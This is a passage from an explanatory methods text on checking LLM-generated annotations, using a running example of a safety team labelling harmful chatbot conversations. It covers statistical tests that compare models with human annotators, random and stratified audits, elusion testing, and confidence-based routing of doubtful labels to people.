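Comparing two averages also doesn't settle how much worse the model may be and still be acceptable, or how much of a difference is due to chance. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test, or alt-test, to produce a yes-or-no decision. They estimate that 50 to 100 items are usually enough, and the test needs at least three human annotators.

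The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model match the people who remain. On each item, a labeller's score is the share of the remaining people who chose the same category. The model's advantage probability is the share of items on which it scores at least as high as the person left out. The person's advantage probability is calculated the same way with the roles reversed, so ties count for both.

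Because model labels are cheaper, the test lets the model do somewhat worse than the person. It subtracts a margin from the person's advantage probability, then uses a t-test to check whether the model's advantage probability is significantly higher than the reduced value. Calderon and colleagues use a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Testing the model against several people gives it several chances to win by luck, so the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure corrects for multiple tests by limiting the expected share of false wins to 5%. The winning rate is the share of people the model beats after this correction, and the model passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

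Suppose three skilled annotators label 100 conversations that the safety team has chosen so that harmful ones are common. With two categories and three people, a person matches the other two better than the model does only where all three people agree and the model differs, which happens on 12 conversations. The model matches better where it agrees with the other two and the person doesn't.

| Person left out | Model closer | Person closer | Ties | Model's advantage probability | Person's advantage probability | p-value at a margin of 0.15 |
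|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 76 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.0015 |
| B | 4 | 12 | 84 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.039 |
| C | 2 | 12 | 86 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.085 |

With three people, the correction sets the threshold at 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the middle one and 0.027 for the largest. The model therefore beats only A, and it fails because its winning rate is one third. Without the correction, it would also have beaten B and passed.

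The choice of margin matters even more. If the team classed its annotators as experts and used 0.2, the model would beat all three, but at 0.1 it would beat none. Changing the margin doesn't change the labels, including the 12 on which the model disagreed with every annotator. The team should therefore fix the margin before it sees any results, and read those 12 conversations whatever the result.

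The basic test can also pass a useless model when a category is rare. Suppose the team draws 100 conversations at random, five are harmful, and all three annotators label all 100 correctly. A program that never flags anything mislabels the five harmful conversations and agrees with the annotators on the other 95. Even at the strictest margin, 0.1, the p-value against each annotator is 0.012, so the program beats all three under the test. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified procedure for unbalanced labels, and the safety team would need it for any random sample.

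Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs from 2024 on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. A model's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would pass. When GPT-4o sorted pairs of words into 16 kinds of relationship, it matched the majority label only 38% of the time but passed because the crowd workers agreed with each other only 33% of the time. When it compared pairs of chatbot conversations, it matched the majority 68% of the time but didn't beat any of the experts.

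Results also varied between labels within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed for colour features, such as a bluish glow, but the models struggled with shape features, such as an irregular border. A model can therefore pass on a codebook as a whole but fail on some of its categories.

### The AltRA-Test

The alt-test requires a record of who assigned each label, and it works best when the same people label every item. Large projects often split items among many annotators who each label a few, and published datasets may omit annotators' identities. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which three of the alt-test's creators helped write, found that 11 of its 20 datasets didn't meet the alt-test's requirements. Its version of the test, published in November, requires only that each item have at least three human labels.

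The AltRA-Test measures what happens to agreement when the model replaces one person. It draws a random sample of items with replacement, as in any bootstrap, and three human labels for each item. It then makes a copy of these panels in which the model's label replaces one of the three human labels, chosen at random. Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panels is R_h and for the mixed panels R_m. The test calculates

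adjusted gap = R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h)

and repeats the whole procedure, 300 times in the published experiments. The model passes if the 5th percentile of the adjusted gaps is above zero. This is a non-inferiority test, which means that the model may do better than a person but not worse by more than the margin.

The last term is the margin, which allows disagreement to grow by at most a tenth. If alpha between people is 0.70, alpha for the mixed panels can be up to 0.03 lower, and if it is 0.90, up to 0.01 lower. With panels of more than three people, the margin shrinks in proportion, because replacing one label then has less effect on alpha.

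Under this rule, the program that never flags anything fails when compared with the three perfect annotators. Their alpha is 1, so the margin is zero and any loss of agreement means failure.

The running example is less clear-cut because the result depends on the sample size. If each person mislabels a random 4% of conversations, alpha is 0.51 between people and 0.49 for panels that include the model. The model is slightly more accurate than the people overall, but it misses 20% of the harmful conversations, while each person misses only 4%. The loss of about 0.03 is within the margin of 0.05, so the model would pass with enough data. In a random sample of 100 conversations, with about five harmful ones, the uncertainty in alpha would be several times larger than the 0.02 left in the margin, and the model would usually fail.

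Omar and colleagues chose the figure of a tenth from simulations in which they knew the correct labels and could make the model more or less accurate than the people. With 200 items, the test passed 98% of the better models and fewer than 5% of the worse ones. With 100 items, it passed 88% of the better models. It also accepted more good models than the alt-test did when both tests wrongly accepted models at the same rate. These simulations used four categories, and they note that tasks with only two categories need more items.

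They also checked the test against known answers on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that people label correctly 94% of the time. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is good evidence that the test works where people are mostly right, but it comes from one dataset, on which few people would dispute the answers.

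### Where models pass and fail

The 20 datasets cover text, images, audio and video. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, but not every model could handle every kind of data, which left 201 model-dataset pairs. With the default prompt, which has the model reason step by step before answering, 71 pairs (35.3%) passed. When each model used its best prompt for each dataset, 95 pairs (47.3%) passed.

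The second figure is somewhat generous, because a model that can try up to five prompts has more chances to pass by luck. A majority vote over three prompts, which a project could choose in advance, passed 41.3% of the time. The average also includes 11 small open models; Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the test, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

About 100 items were often enough. Among models that passed with 300 items, the minimum needed to pass averaged 115. That average excludes models that failed, so it doesn't show how many items a project needs to be confident that a failure is real.

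The dataset mattered more than the model or the prompt, as four of the text datasets show. The alphas for mixed panels come from the default prompt.

| Dataset | Alpha between people | Margin | Alpha for panels with a model | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (sentiment of restaurant reviews) | 0.72 | 0.028 | 0.77 to 0.79 | All 11 |
| DICES-350 (safety of chatbot conversations) | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.06 to 0.22 | 4 of 11, each with its best prompt |
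| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.069 | 0.01 to 0.18 | None |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.18 to 0.61 | None |

On CEBaB, even a small model, with three billion parameters, raised agreement when it replaced a person. On Loneliness, people agreed almost perfectly, and every model did badly. Even with the best model in the panel, disagreement rose from 0.10 to 0.39. That is far more than any project would accept, so the strict margin doesn't explain the poor results. The model takes part in two of the three pairs in each panel, so its agreement with people must have been only about 0.46. High agreement between people therefore doesn't mean that a task is easy for a model. People may share knowledge or a reading of the codebook that the prompt doesn't convey.

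DICES-350 is the closest of these to the safety team's task, but its result is the hardest to use. Its alpha of 0.20 is the lowest at which Omar and colleagues recommend the test. Below 0.1, the margin becomes so wide that a model labelling at random starts to pass. At 0.20, a pass shows only that the model reproduces the little the raters agreed on.

### When higher agreement is a fault

The AltRA-Test counts higher agreement as an improvement, and in 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt, the model raised agreement. That criterion suits projects that need one correct label for each item, but not projects meant to measure how people's opinions differ, because a model that always gives the typical answer makes opinion look more uniform than it is.

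*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) introduced the Statistical Turing Test, which checks whether a model can join a group of annotators without changing how the group behaves. The test substitutes the model for each person in turn and compares alpha for the mixed groups with alpha for the original group. It uses two one-sided tests to check for equivalence, so a model can fail by making the group either much less consistent or much more consistent.

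Omar and colleagues also offer an equivalence version of the AltRA-Test. All 11 models that passed on CEBaB would fail it, because they raised alpha by 0.05 to 0.07, which exceeds the margin of 0.028. That would be a poor reason to reject a model for labeling the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but a good one if the safety team wanted to know how differently users react to the same advice.

### What passing doesn't establish

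Passing the test justifies replacing one annotator, not the whole group. Suppose three people are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. A model that is right 92% of the time is better than any of them, and with enough items it should pass. But the three people's majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. If the team replaced all three with the model, the error rate would rise from 2.8% to 8%. Running the model three times wouldn't help much, since it would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

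None of these tests can detect errors that people and the model share, such as the missed dieting advice. Omar and colleagues list this as a limit of their test. A model may also have learned people's errors directly if its training data included a public dataset and its human labels. A team can reduce this risk by testing on its own unpublished items.

#### Weak annotators

A model can also pass because the human annotators are bad at the task. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose weak annotators to justify using an LLM. A project could also easily choose weak annotators by accident, if it recruits crowd workers for a task that needs training. Calderon and colleagues advise researchers to describe the annotators and publish their labels and their agreement with each other. If agreement is low, the margin should be below 0.1 and the sample larger.

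Low agreement among people doesn't always help the model in the alt-test. When the remaining people contradict one another, there is little consensus to match, so neither the model nor the person left out can gain a clear lead. A failure may then reflect a vague codebook rather than a poor model. Before blaming the model, the team should check whether people agree on clear cases.

#### Minority views

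Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categories, a model gets a perfect advantage probability on the alt-test by always choosing the label that most annotators chose. If four out of five annotators consider a joke harmless and the fifth, a member of the group it mocks, disagrees, the ideal model by this standard labels it harmless.

The AltRA-Test has a similar weakness, because it draws the replaced label from the whole pool. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different views and found that a model that followed the larger group usually passed. They then ran the test on DICES-350 separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models had passed when all the raters were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, passed in every group. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, failed among Latinx raters.

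Omar and colleagues see this as a misalignment that the pooled test averaged out. They may be right, but a model can also fail a non-inferiority test because the data are too noisy to rule out a loss. The three failures also depend on the same raters' labels, so they aren't independent findings. The failures are still a good reason to look at the conversations on which Latinx raters and the models differed, and perhaps to keep people labeling categories where groups disagree. The safety team could run the same check if it had at least three labels per conversation from each group.

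### When the human labels come from AI

All of these comparisons assume that people wrote the human labels. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media, reports that this isn't always true. The contractors in the story rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers, and their instructions forbid them to use AI. Two of the three OpenAI contractors Cox interviewed said that people had been fired for using it. One said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands.

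Cox gives no count, so we can't work out from the story what share of labels is affected. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, confirmed that it removes people from a project once it establishes that they used AI. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Random answers lower agreement between people, and answers copied from AI raise people's agreement with the model, so both make the model look better by comparison.

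The running example shows roughly how large the effect is. Two people who each mislabel a random 4% of the 20,000 conversations disagree with each other on 1,536, and each disagrees with the model on 1,508, so the model and the people look about equally good. Now suppose each person secretly copies the model's label on a random fifth of the conversations.

| | No copying | Each person copies a fifth |
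|---|---|---|
| Two people disagree | 1,536 | 1,466 |
| A person and the model disagree | 1,508 | 1,206 |

The model now appears clearly better than a second person, though its labels haven't changed. If people copied from a different model, the effect would be smaller, but perhaps not by much, because the two models in the Essential-Web comparison agreed with each other far more than people did.

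Category labels copied from an LLM are hard to detect. According to Cox, the people who review contractors' work have instructions in an internal document not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They look instead for repeated words, certain punctuation habits and work that arrives too quickly. Only speed can be checked for a category label, and a fast annotator may be experienced rather than copying.

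Unusually high agreement with the model doesn't prove copying either, since a model that makes few random mistakes can produce it. A better check is to include items that the model is known to get wrong and a careful person gets right. An annotator who works alone will get most of them right, while one who copies will repeat the model's mistakes. The team can find such items among disagreements it has already adjudicated, as long as the annotators couldn't consult a chatbot when they labeled them.

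## How many labels to check, and how to draw the sample

An audit estimates how many of the model's labels are wrong, including those nobody will review, so the sample has to be random. The people who code the sample must not see the pre-labels, or any model errors they miss will be counted as correct.

### Why the sample has to be random

Many teams check the labels that look most doubtful, which helps them fix errors but doesn't show how common errors are overall. Suppose the model in the running example reports low confidence on 2,000 of the 20,000 conversations, and these contain 400 of its 770 errors. A team that reads 300 of the 2,000 will find about 60 errors, a rate of 20%, when the true rate across all 20,000 is 3.85%. The team still won't know whether the other 18,000 labels contain 370 errors or none. Reading only flagged conversations has the same problem, because it can reveal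 false flags but not conversations the model missed.

The team can still concentrate on doubtful items if every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection. If it also reads a random 300 of the other 18,000 conversations, it will find about 6 errors. Each doubtful conversation it reads represents 6.7 in that group, and each of the others it reads represents 60. Weighting the 60 errors from the doubtful group and the 6 from the other group gives 60 × 6.7 + 6 × 60, or about 760 errors, close to the true 770.

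A sampling plan can unintentionally exclude items. Harris describes a test of sequential sampling, in which verifiers check codes in order and stop once they have enough evidence to accept or reject a batch. In theory, this would have reduced the number of hospital record codes to check from 500 per batch to 61. But errors tend to cluster, and codes after the stopping point had no chance of selection, so the estimated error rate was biased. The National Center for Health Statistics switched to sampling in stages, with each stage spread over the entire batch.

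### Precision from the flags, misses from the rest

A simple random sample of 600 conversations would include only about 41 that the model flagged. If 24 of those were harmful, the 95% interval for precision (the share of flags that are right) would run from about 42% to 74%. Stratified sampling divides the collection into groups and samples each separately, so the team can check more flagged conversations and get a narrower interval. The safety team could read 300 of the 1,370 flagged conversations and 300 of the 18,630 unflagged ones. If 175 of the 300 flagged ones were harmful, the estimated precision would be 58%, with an interval of about 53% to 64%.

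These binomial intervals contain the true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. If the true rate were at the lower end, a count at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, the same would be true of a count at least as low. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors fails for small counts. For example, it gives an interval from 0 to 0 when the sample contains no errors.

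To estimate the overall error rate, the team has to weight the two groups by their size.

| Group | Conversations | Read | Errors found | Each reading stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,370 | 300 | 125 | 4.6 | 571 |
| Unflagged | 18,630 | 300 | 3 | 62.1 | 186 |
| Total | 20,000 | 600 | 128 | | 757 |

The weighted estimate is 757 errors, or 3.8%, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for a simple random sample of the same size. Without weights, the team would report 128 errors in 600 readings, or 21%.

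Published validations often balance the sample in this way but report an unweighted figure. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three annotators labelled 100 of 3,171 messages to chatbots as collaborative or directive. The sample was balanced across three tasks and the classifier's two labels so that easy agreement on a dominant label couldn't inflate the result. That is a good reason to stratify, but the kappa of 0.27 between the classifier and the human majority describes the balanced sample, not the full set of messages. Kappa was 0.20 on one task and 0.40 on another, but each task had only about 33 messages, so the difference could easily be chance.

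#### How many harmful conversations did the model miss?

In the table above, each miss in the sample stands for 62 conversations, so one more or one fewer changes the estimate a lot. For 3 misses in 300 readings, the interval runs from 38 to about 540 misses in the whole collection. The next table shows how the range narrows with larger samples, assuming the team has checked every flag and found that 800 are right.

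| Unflagged conversations read | Time at two minutes each | Misses found | 95% interval for all misses | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 hours | 3 | 38 to 540 | 60% to 95% |
| 1,000 | 33 hours | 11 | 102 to 365 | 69% to 89% |
| 3,000 | 100 hours | 32 | 136 to 280 | 74% to 85% |

Checking all 1,370 flags takes about 46 hours and removes the false ones. After that, the best way for a team to find out what it has missed is to read unflagged conversations.

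A sample can also contain no misses. The true miss rate among unflagged conversations is 200 in 18,630, or about 1.1%, so the chance that 300 random ones include none is 0.989³⁰⁰, or about 4%. The team would then want to know how high the rate could still be. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no misses in n readings is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). With 300 readings, the upper limit is 1%, or about 186 missed conversations.

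The true number, 200, is just above that limit, because this is one of the unlucky samples that a 95% limit allows for. Even at the limit, with 186 harmful conversations missed and 800 found, the model would have missed almost one in five. A report that said only that a check of 300 labels found no missed cases would make the model seem much better than that.

Auditors' mistakes can also inflate the estimate. If an auditor wrongly calls 1% of harmless conversations harmful, reading 300 unflagged conversations will add about 3 false misses to the roughly 3 real ones, doubling the estimate. Someone should therefore adjudicate every unflagged conversation that the auditor calls harmful, about six in this example.

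### Rare categories and missed documents in lawsuits

A sample with no misses is weaker evidence when the category is rarer. Suppose only 1% of the 20,000 conversations are harmful and the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The model then finds 160 harmful conversations and misses 40, among 19,246 unflagged ones. A random sample of 300 unflagged conversations would contain no misses 54% of the time. The upper limit on the share of unflagged conversations that are harmful would still be 1%, or 192 conversations, so the team couldn't rule out that the model had missed more than it found.

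The rule of three also gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, which is 3 divided by the rate. The most common severe problem in the study of Claude conversations occurred in 0.076% of them, so people would need to read about 3,900 conversations to have that chance of seeing it. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same calculation to 100,000 model-graded conversations and finds that a problem must occur in at least about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing. A model can grade that many conversations, but people can't audit nearly as many.

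One way to find more misses with the same amount of reading is to sample more heavily where they are likely. Suppose a second model with a lower threshold picks out 1,000 of the 18,630 unflagged conversations in the original example, and these contain 150 of the 200 misses. Reading 300 of them and 300 of the rest gives a standard error of about 58 missed conversations, compared with 78 for a simple random sample of 600. However, this doesn't give a much stronger guarantee, because the remaining 17,630 could still contain about 176 misses even if the 300 read from that group include none.

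Lawyers have the same problem when one side in a lawsuit has to hand over all relevant documents from a large collection. In technology-assisted review, a model helps sort the documents and people read only some of them. To check for missed documents, reviewers can draw a random sample from those they are about to discard and count the relevant ones. This is an elusion test, and the elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. The safety team's sample of unflagged conversations is the same test, with a true elusion rate of 1.1%.

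A low elusion rate can be misleading. If 1% of conversations are harmful, a program that never flags anything has an elusion rate of only 1%. Reviewers therefore have to convert the rate into recall (sensitivity) by comparing the estimated number of relevant items missed with the number found.

*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of how vendors and commentators use statistics, argues that a "margin of error of ±5% at a 95% confidence level" means only that someone drew a random sample of 385. That margin applies to proportions of the whole sample. Recall is measured only on relevant documents, so guaranteeing ±5 points takes 385 relevant documents, which would require a simple random sample of about 7,700 at 5% prevalence. The paper also objects to the suggestion that only the software needs validation, and not keyword searches or manual review. By the same reasoning, if people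 label part of a collection, the audit should cover their labels too.

The interval also matters when a team decides whether the result is good enough. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines one rule that stops a review when estimated recall reaches the target, and a stricter one that stops it only when the lower end of the 95% interval does. Both rules estimate recall with a statistical model instead of a random sample, so they depend on that model being right. If the safety team required 70% sensitivity, its 300 readings would pass the first kind of rule with an estimate of 81%, but only the sample of 3,000 would pass the stricter kind. The team should fix the sample size beforehand, because adding conversations until the result passes makes a pass by chance more likely.

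### Separate samples for languages and other groups

An audit of the whole collection can hide a group on which the model does badly. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 conversations are in Hindi, and the model finds only 40 of the 100 harmful ones among them. It finds 760 of the 900 harmful ones in other languages, so its overall sensitivity is 80%. A random 300 unflagged conversations would include about 31 in Hindi, with perhaps one miss (a harmful conversation the model didn't flag). If the team instead read 300 unflagged Hindi conversations and found 9 misses, the interval for sensitivity in Hindi would be about 27% to 60%, below the 84% in other languages.

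A small group needs almost as large a sample as a big one, since precision depends mainly on the number of items read. Five languages at 300 readings each would take 50 hours, so it makes sense to check only the groups where a poor result would change what the team does. *How People Use ChatGPT*, the 2026 study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, had 194 hand-labelled conversations, or fewer than 50 per country on average. At that size, a measured accuracy of 90% in one country would have an interval of roughly 77% to 97%.

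The audit should also use the same kind of input as the finished work. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) compared researchers' labels with the final classifier's output on the original multilingual conversations, because the study would use the classifier on conversations in that form.

### What to audit again after a change

An error rate applies only to the combination of model, prompt, codebook and data it was measured on. If any of these changes, the old audit does not cover the new labels.

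After changing the model or prompt, the team can save work by comparing the old and new labels on the whole collection. Suppose they differ on 600 conversations. With two categories, each of those changes either fixes an error or creates one, and the two versions make the same mistakes everywhere else. If the team independently codes a random 200 of the 600 and finds that 133 of the changes fixed errors, the new version has about 200 fewer errors, with an interval of roughly 120 to 275. The team can subtract that from its old estimate of total errors to get a new one. This doesn't work after the codebook changes, because the correct labels may have changed as well.

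New data need a new sample of labels to check. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in the later part of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The spikes seemed to come from automated use, with many identically worded prompts for tasks such as translation, so the study used only conversations from before September 2024. Checking labels on those earlier conversations would have been a poor guide to a classifier's errors on the later ones.

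Sampling the same product differently can change the results. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes monthly statistics on ChatGPT use, based on a sample in which every message has the same chance of selection. An earlier study sampled conversations and then picked one message from each, which gives long conversations less weight. OpenAI notes that some of the published shares differ as a result. According to the accompanying guide, OpenAI also weights messages by day because its logging system changed over time, but this has a minor effect, with no weight above 1.5.

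When data arrive continuously, a small random audit every month can reveal gradual changes, but only slowly. If the safety team reads 300 unflagged conversations a month, it will find about 3 misses on average, or about 6 if the miss rate doubles. But even with no change, about one month in nine would have 6 or more. The team should combine several months or read a larger sample before concluding that the model has got worse.

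#### Keeping prompt development separate

Items used to improve the prompt can't also be used to audit it. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 300 conversations, and each prompt has a true error rate of 3.85%. If the prompts' mistakes are unrelated, the best one will typically appear to have an error rate of about 2%, just by luck. Prompts for the same model tend to share mistakes, which reduces the effect, but the best prompt's measured error rate will still tend to be too low.

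The usual way to avoid fitting a prompt to the items used to evaluate it is to develop the prompt on one set and measure it on another. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* did this for a classifier that sorted conversations by area of life. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.74, and the results were nearly identical on the two sets, so there was little sign that the researchers had fitted the prompt to the development items. If a team rewrites the prompt to fix errors found in an audit, the audit set becomes development data, and the next audit needs new items.

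### When nobody may read the real data

For the 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers had to check classifiers on messages they weren't allowed to read. Software removed personal details, LLMs classified the messages, and the researchers saw only the labels. The study covered 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. The four-country study has the same title and reuses some of the 2025 study's classifiers.

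*How People Use ChatGPT* validated its classifiers on WildChat, whose users had agreed to share their conversations. Deming writes in his newsletter, forklightning, that the team checked every classification prompt against human judgements of WildChat messages. A commentary on the Thoughtful Technologist site reports that the validation used 149 conversations, and that kappa between human annotators was 0.46 for the topic of a conversation and 0.13 for the quality of the interaction. At 0.13, annotators hardly agreed beyond chance, so their quality labels were not a usable standard for judging the model.

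The study's sample of 149 averaged about six conversations for each of the 24 topics. This is a bigger problem than the one raised in the commentary, that 149 is a tiny sample for classifying millions of messages. The number of messages hardly matters, because a random 149 would give about the same precision for 20,000 messages as for 20 million.

One of those topics is relationships and personal reflection, which made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. A sample of 149 with the same mix would include about three such messages. Even if the check had found no missed messages on this topic, the rule of three would put the upper limit on missed messages at about 2% of all messages, roughly the topic's measured share. Deming uses the 1.9% to reject a claim that therapy and companionship are the top use of generative AI. His argument still holds, because even if missed messages raised the share to 4%,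 it would be far below the 28% for practical guidance. But a check of this size can't distinguish a true share of 1.9% from one of 3%.

#### What carries over from stand-in data

Precision doesn't carry over to data with a different prevalence. If the safety team tested its model on public conversations and 20% were harmful, 87% of the flags would be right. On the team's own private conversations, where 5% are harmful, only 58% of the flags would be right, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity and specificity are more likely to carry over, but they can change too if the private conversations are longer, newer or more intimate.

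Sheahan and Carroll tested how well WildChat represents current use. They had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of its conversations, and used GPT-5 Thinking to grade the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour. They compared the resulting rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. For three of the models, the WildChat rates were off by a factor of about three on average. Across all five, 95% of the WildChat rates were within a factor of about 11 of the real ones. Errors were around 37 times larger for six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

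A factor of three is good enough to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but not to compare two similar models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Recent private data gave more accurate predictions. The comparison by Sheahan and Carroll used model-assigned grades for both sets of conversations, so it tests whether the public conversations are representative but provides little evidence about whether the grades are correct.

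*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) checked each of its 25 classifiers for emotional cues against only a small set of internal examples. It treats the classifiers' results as descriptive statistics, not as precise descriptions of individual conversations. That is a sensible limit on how to use the labels, but the totals can still be wrong, because a classifier that always misses the same kind of conversation will make the total too low.

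A team can also ask users for permission to read their conversations. The four-country study paid 1,252 people to donate their ChatGPT histories, so a person could check labels on real conversations. Its 35% precision for "Expressing" may not apply to OpenAI's results, because OpenAI classified single messages, while the study labelled whole conversations from their opening turns. The donors were also people who do paid online tasks and were willing to share their histories, so the most private conversations may still be missing.

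## Finding boundary cases and sending them to people

A random audit estimates how many of the model's labels are wrong, but it finds only the wrong labels in the sample. To correct the rest, the safety team has to predict which of its 20,000 pre-labels are doubtful and send those conversations to people. A second reading will settle some of them, but others will stay doubtful however many people read them, because the readers lack a fact or a rule they need to decide.

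### Four sources of doubt

| Source | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The assistant recommends a dose that the codebook lists as dangerous, and the model doesn't flag it | A person corrects the label |
| Missing information | The assistant approves a dose that is safe only for adults, and the user's age is unknown | More information, if anyone can get it |
| Unclear codebook | The assistant recommends a dangerous diet, and the codebook doesn't mention dieting | A new rule |
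| Real disagreement | The assistant urges a user to leave their partner, and careful readers differ on whether that is harmful | A decision about whose view counts, or a record of the split |

Correcting labels one at a time deals properly only with model error, which may be the smaller part of the problem. Lyberg describes an evaluation of the Swedish Labor Force Survey in which only about 24% of the wrong industry codes were entirely the coder's fault. Most of the rest came from the list of categories or the aids that coders used to apply it. This is one variable in one survey, but an LLM that works from a poor list of categories will have the same trouble.

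Missing information can also make a label wrong even when the coder makes no mistake. In Lyberg's example, a dentist gives "brain surgeon" as their occupation. A coder who assigns the code for brain surgeons has coded correctly, and any number of reviewers would confirm it. More often, the answer is vague and the coder needs details that nobody collected. Lyberg thinks this may be the largest single source of coding errors.

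Careful annotators can disagree when their guidelines leave a rule unstated. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students labelled sentences from TED talks, two students per talk. They decided whether each sentence was evaluative and, if so, whether it expressed a feeling, judged a person's behaviour or assessed a thing. They had instructions to consider the overall meaning of the sentence, but no rule for whether to focus on explicit evaluations, implied ones or both. In "Despite everything, she stood tall and smiled", the smile explicitly expresses a feeling and standing tall implies praise for her character, so a student could defend either label or both.

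Alpha between students was 0.38 on whether a sentence was evaluative, and between 0.19 and 0.23 on the three categories. Imamovic and colleagues conclude that guidelines must specify which kind of evaluation to label. But they didn't test revised guidelines, and other things lowered agreement too: the students weren't native English speakers, many sentences contained more than one evaluation, and the annotators had no time to discuss their differences. Three LLMs agreed somewhat better with a senior researcher, with alphas of 0.23 to 0.47 on the categories. Judgements of people's behaviour were the hardest category for the students and had the lowest F1 for every model, however, which suggests that the category itself was part of the difficulty.

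### Signals that a label may be wrong

The simplest signal of a boundary case is the model's stated confidence. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) showed the model its earlier label for the tone of a political advertisement and asked how likely the label was to be right, from 0 to 1. *Toward Integrating ChatGPT Into Satellite Image Annotation Workflows* (Beck, Kemeter and colleagues, 2025) used such scores in a simulation that sent only low-certainty images to people. This cut the total cost by more than half, with little loss of quality as measured against one expert's labels.

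Models use the confidence scale very differently. Liu and colleagues found that Claude Opus's high-confidence labels agreed with people's labels 54 percentage points more often than its low-confidence labels did. GPT-4o's confidence was also informative but never went above 0.9, so a rule that sent everything below 0.9 to people would have sent them everything. Gemini Flash gave over 91% of its labels a confidence of 0.7 or above, and below 0.9 its confidence predicted little about agreement. A threshold that works for one model can be useless for another, so the team has to test the threshold on its own codebook.

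Stated confidence also tends to cluster on a few values. If a model reports 95% for 15,000 conversations, the team can't pick out the most doubtful 2,000 among them. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes spreading the values out by averaging the numbers the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. These are available because an LLM gives each possible digit a probability as it writes a number. Suppose it writes "95", but the first digit had a 60% chance of being 9 and a 40% chance of being 8. If a 5 was certain as the second digit, the average is 91.

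The same probabilities exist for the label itself. An LLM produces text in units called tokens, and the probability it gives to "harmful" rather than "harmless" measures its confidence without an extra question. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that token probabilities and stated confidence aren't interchangeable, since either can be accurate when the other is not. Token probabilities are also harder to get, because not every model exposes them. *ACT as Human* (2025) points out that this limits one annotation method that relies on them. And if a model writes out its reasoning before the label, the label's probability can be close to 1 even though another run would have reached the other answer.

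Running the model several times can reveal labels that depend on chance, but not mistakes the model makes every time, so a different model is usually a better check. Suppose a second model has the same 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity as the safety team's. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, the two disagree on 1,426 conversations, including 713 of the first model's 770 errors. If it repeats half of the first model's mistakes, they disagree on 770 conversations, including 385 of the errors. Strong models often agree with each other more than people do, so the first case is optimistic.

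#### Training a verifier

A verifier is a separate model that combines several signals to estimate whether a label is right. Wang, Kim and colleagues presented an influential version at the CHI conference on human–computer interaction in 2024. According to a summary by Megagon Labs, the company behind the work, an LLM assigns labels and explains them, a trained verifier scores each label, and people relabel the items with the lowest scores. The verifier used 70 features of the text (such as its readability), 7 of the label (such as its probability) and 73 of the explanation (such as whether it sufficiently supported the label). It was better at finding wrong labels than the label's probability alone.

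Later systems kept the three steps but changed the verifier. According to *ACT as Human*, one uses the annotating model's own probabilities, another uses a second LLM, and a third trains a small statistical model to identify errors. Training that small model requires human labels, which is a problem at the start of a project, but very few are needed to begin. In one sampling strategy from *Large Language Model Hacking*, a small model starts from 25 human labels, helps choose the texts that people label next, and is retrained with each new batch.

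### Calibration and confident errors

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the labels are right, so 90% of labels with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group labels into bands of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by band size.

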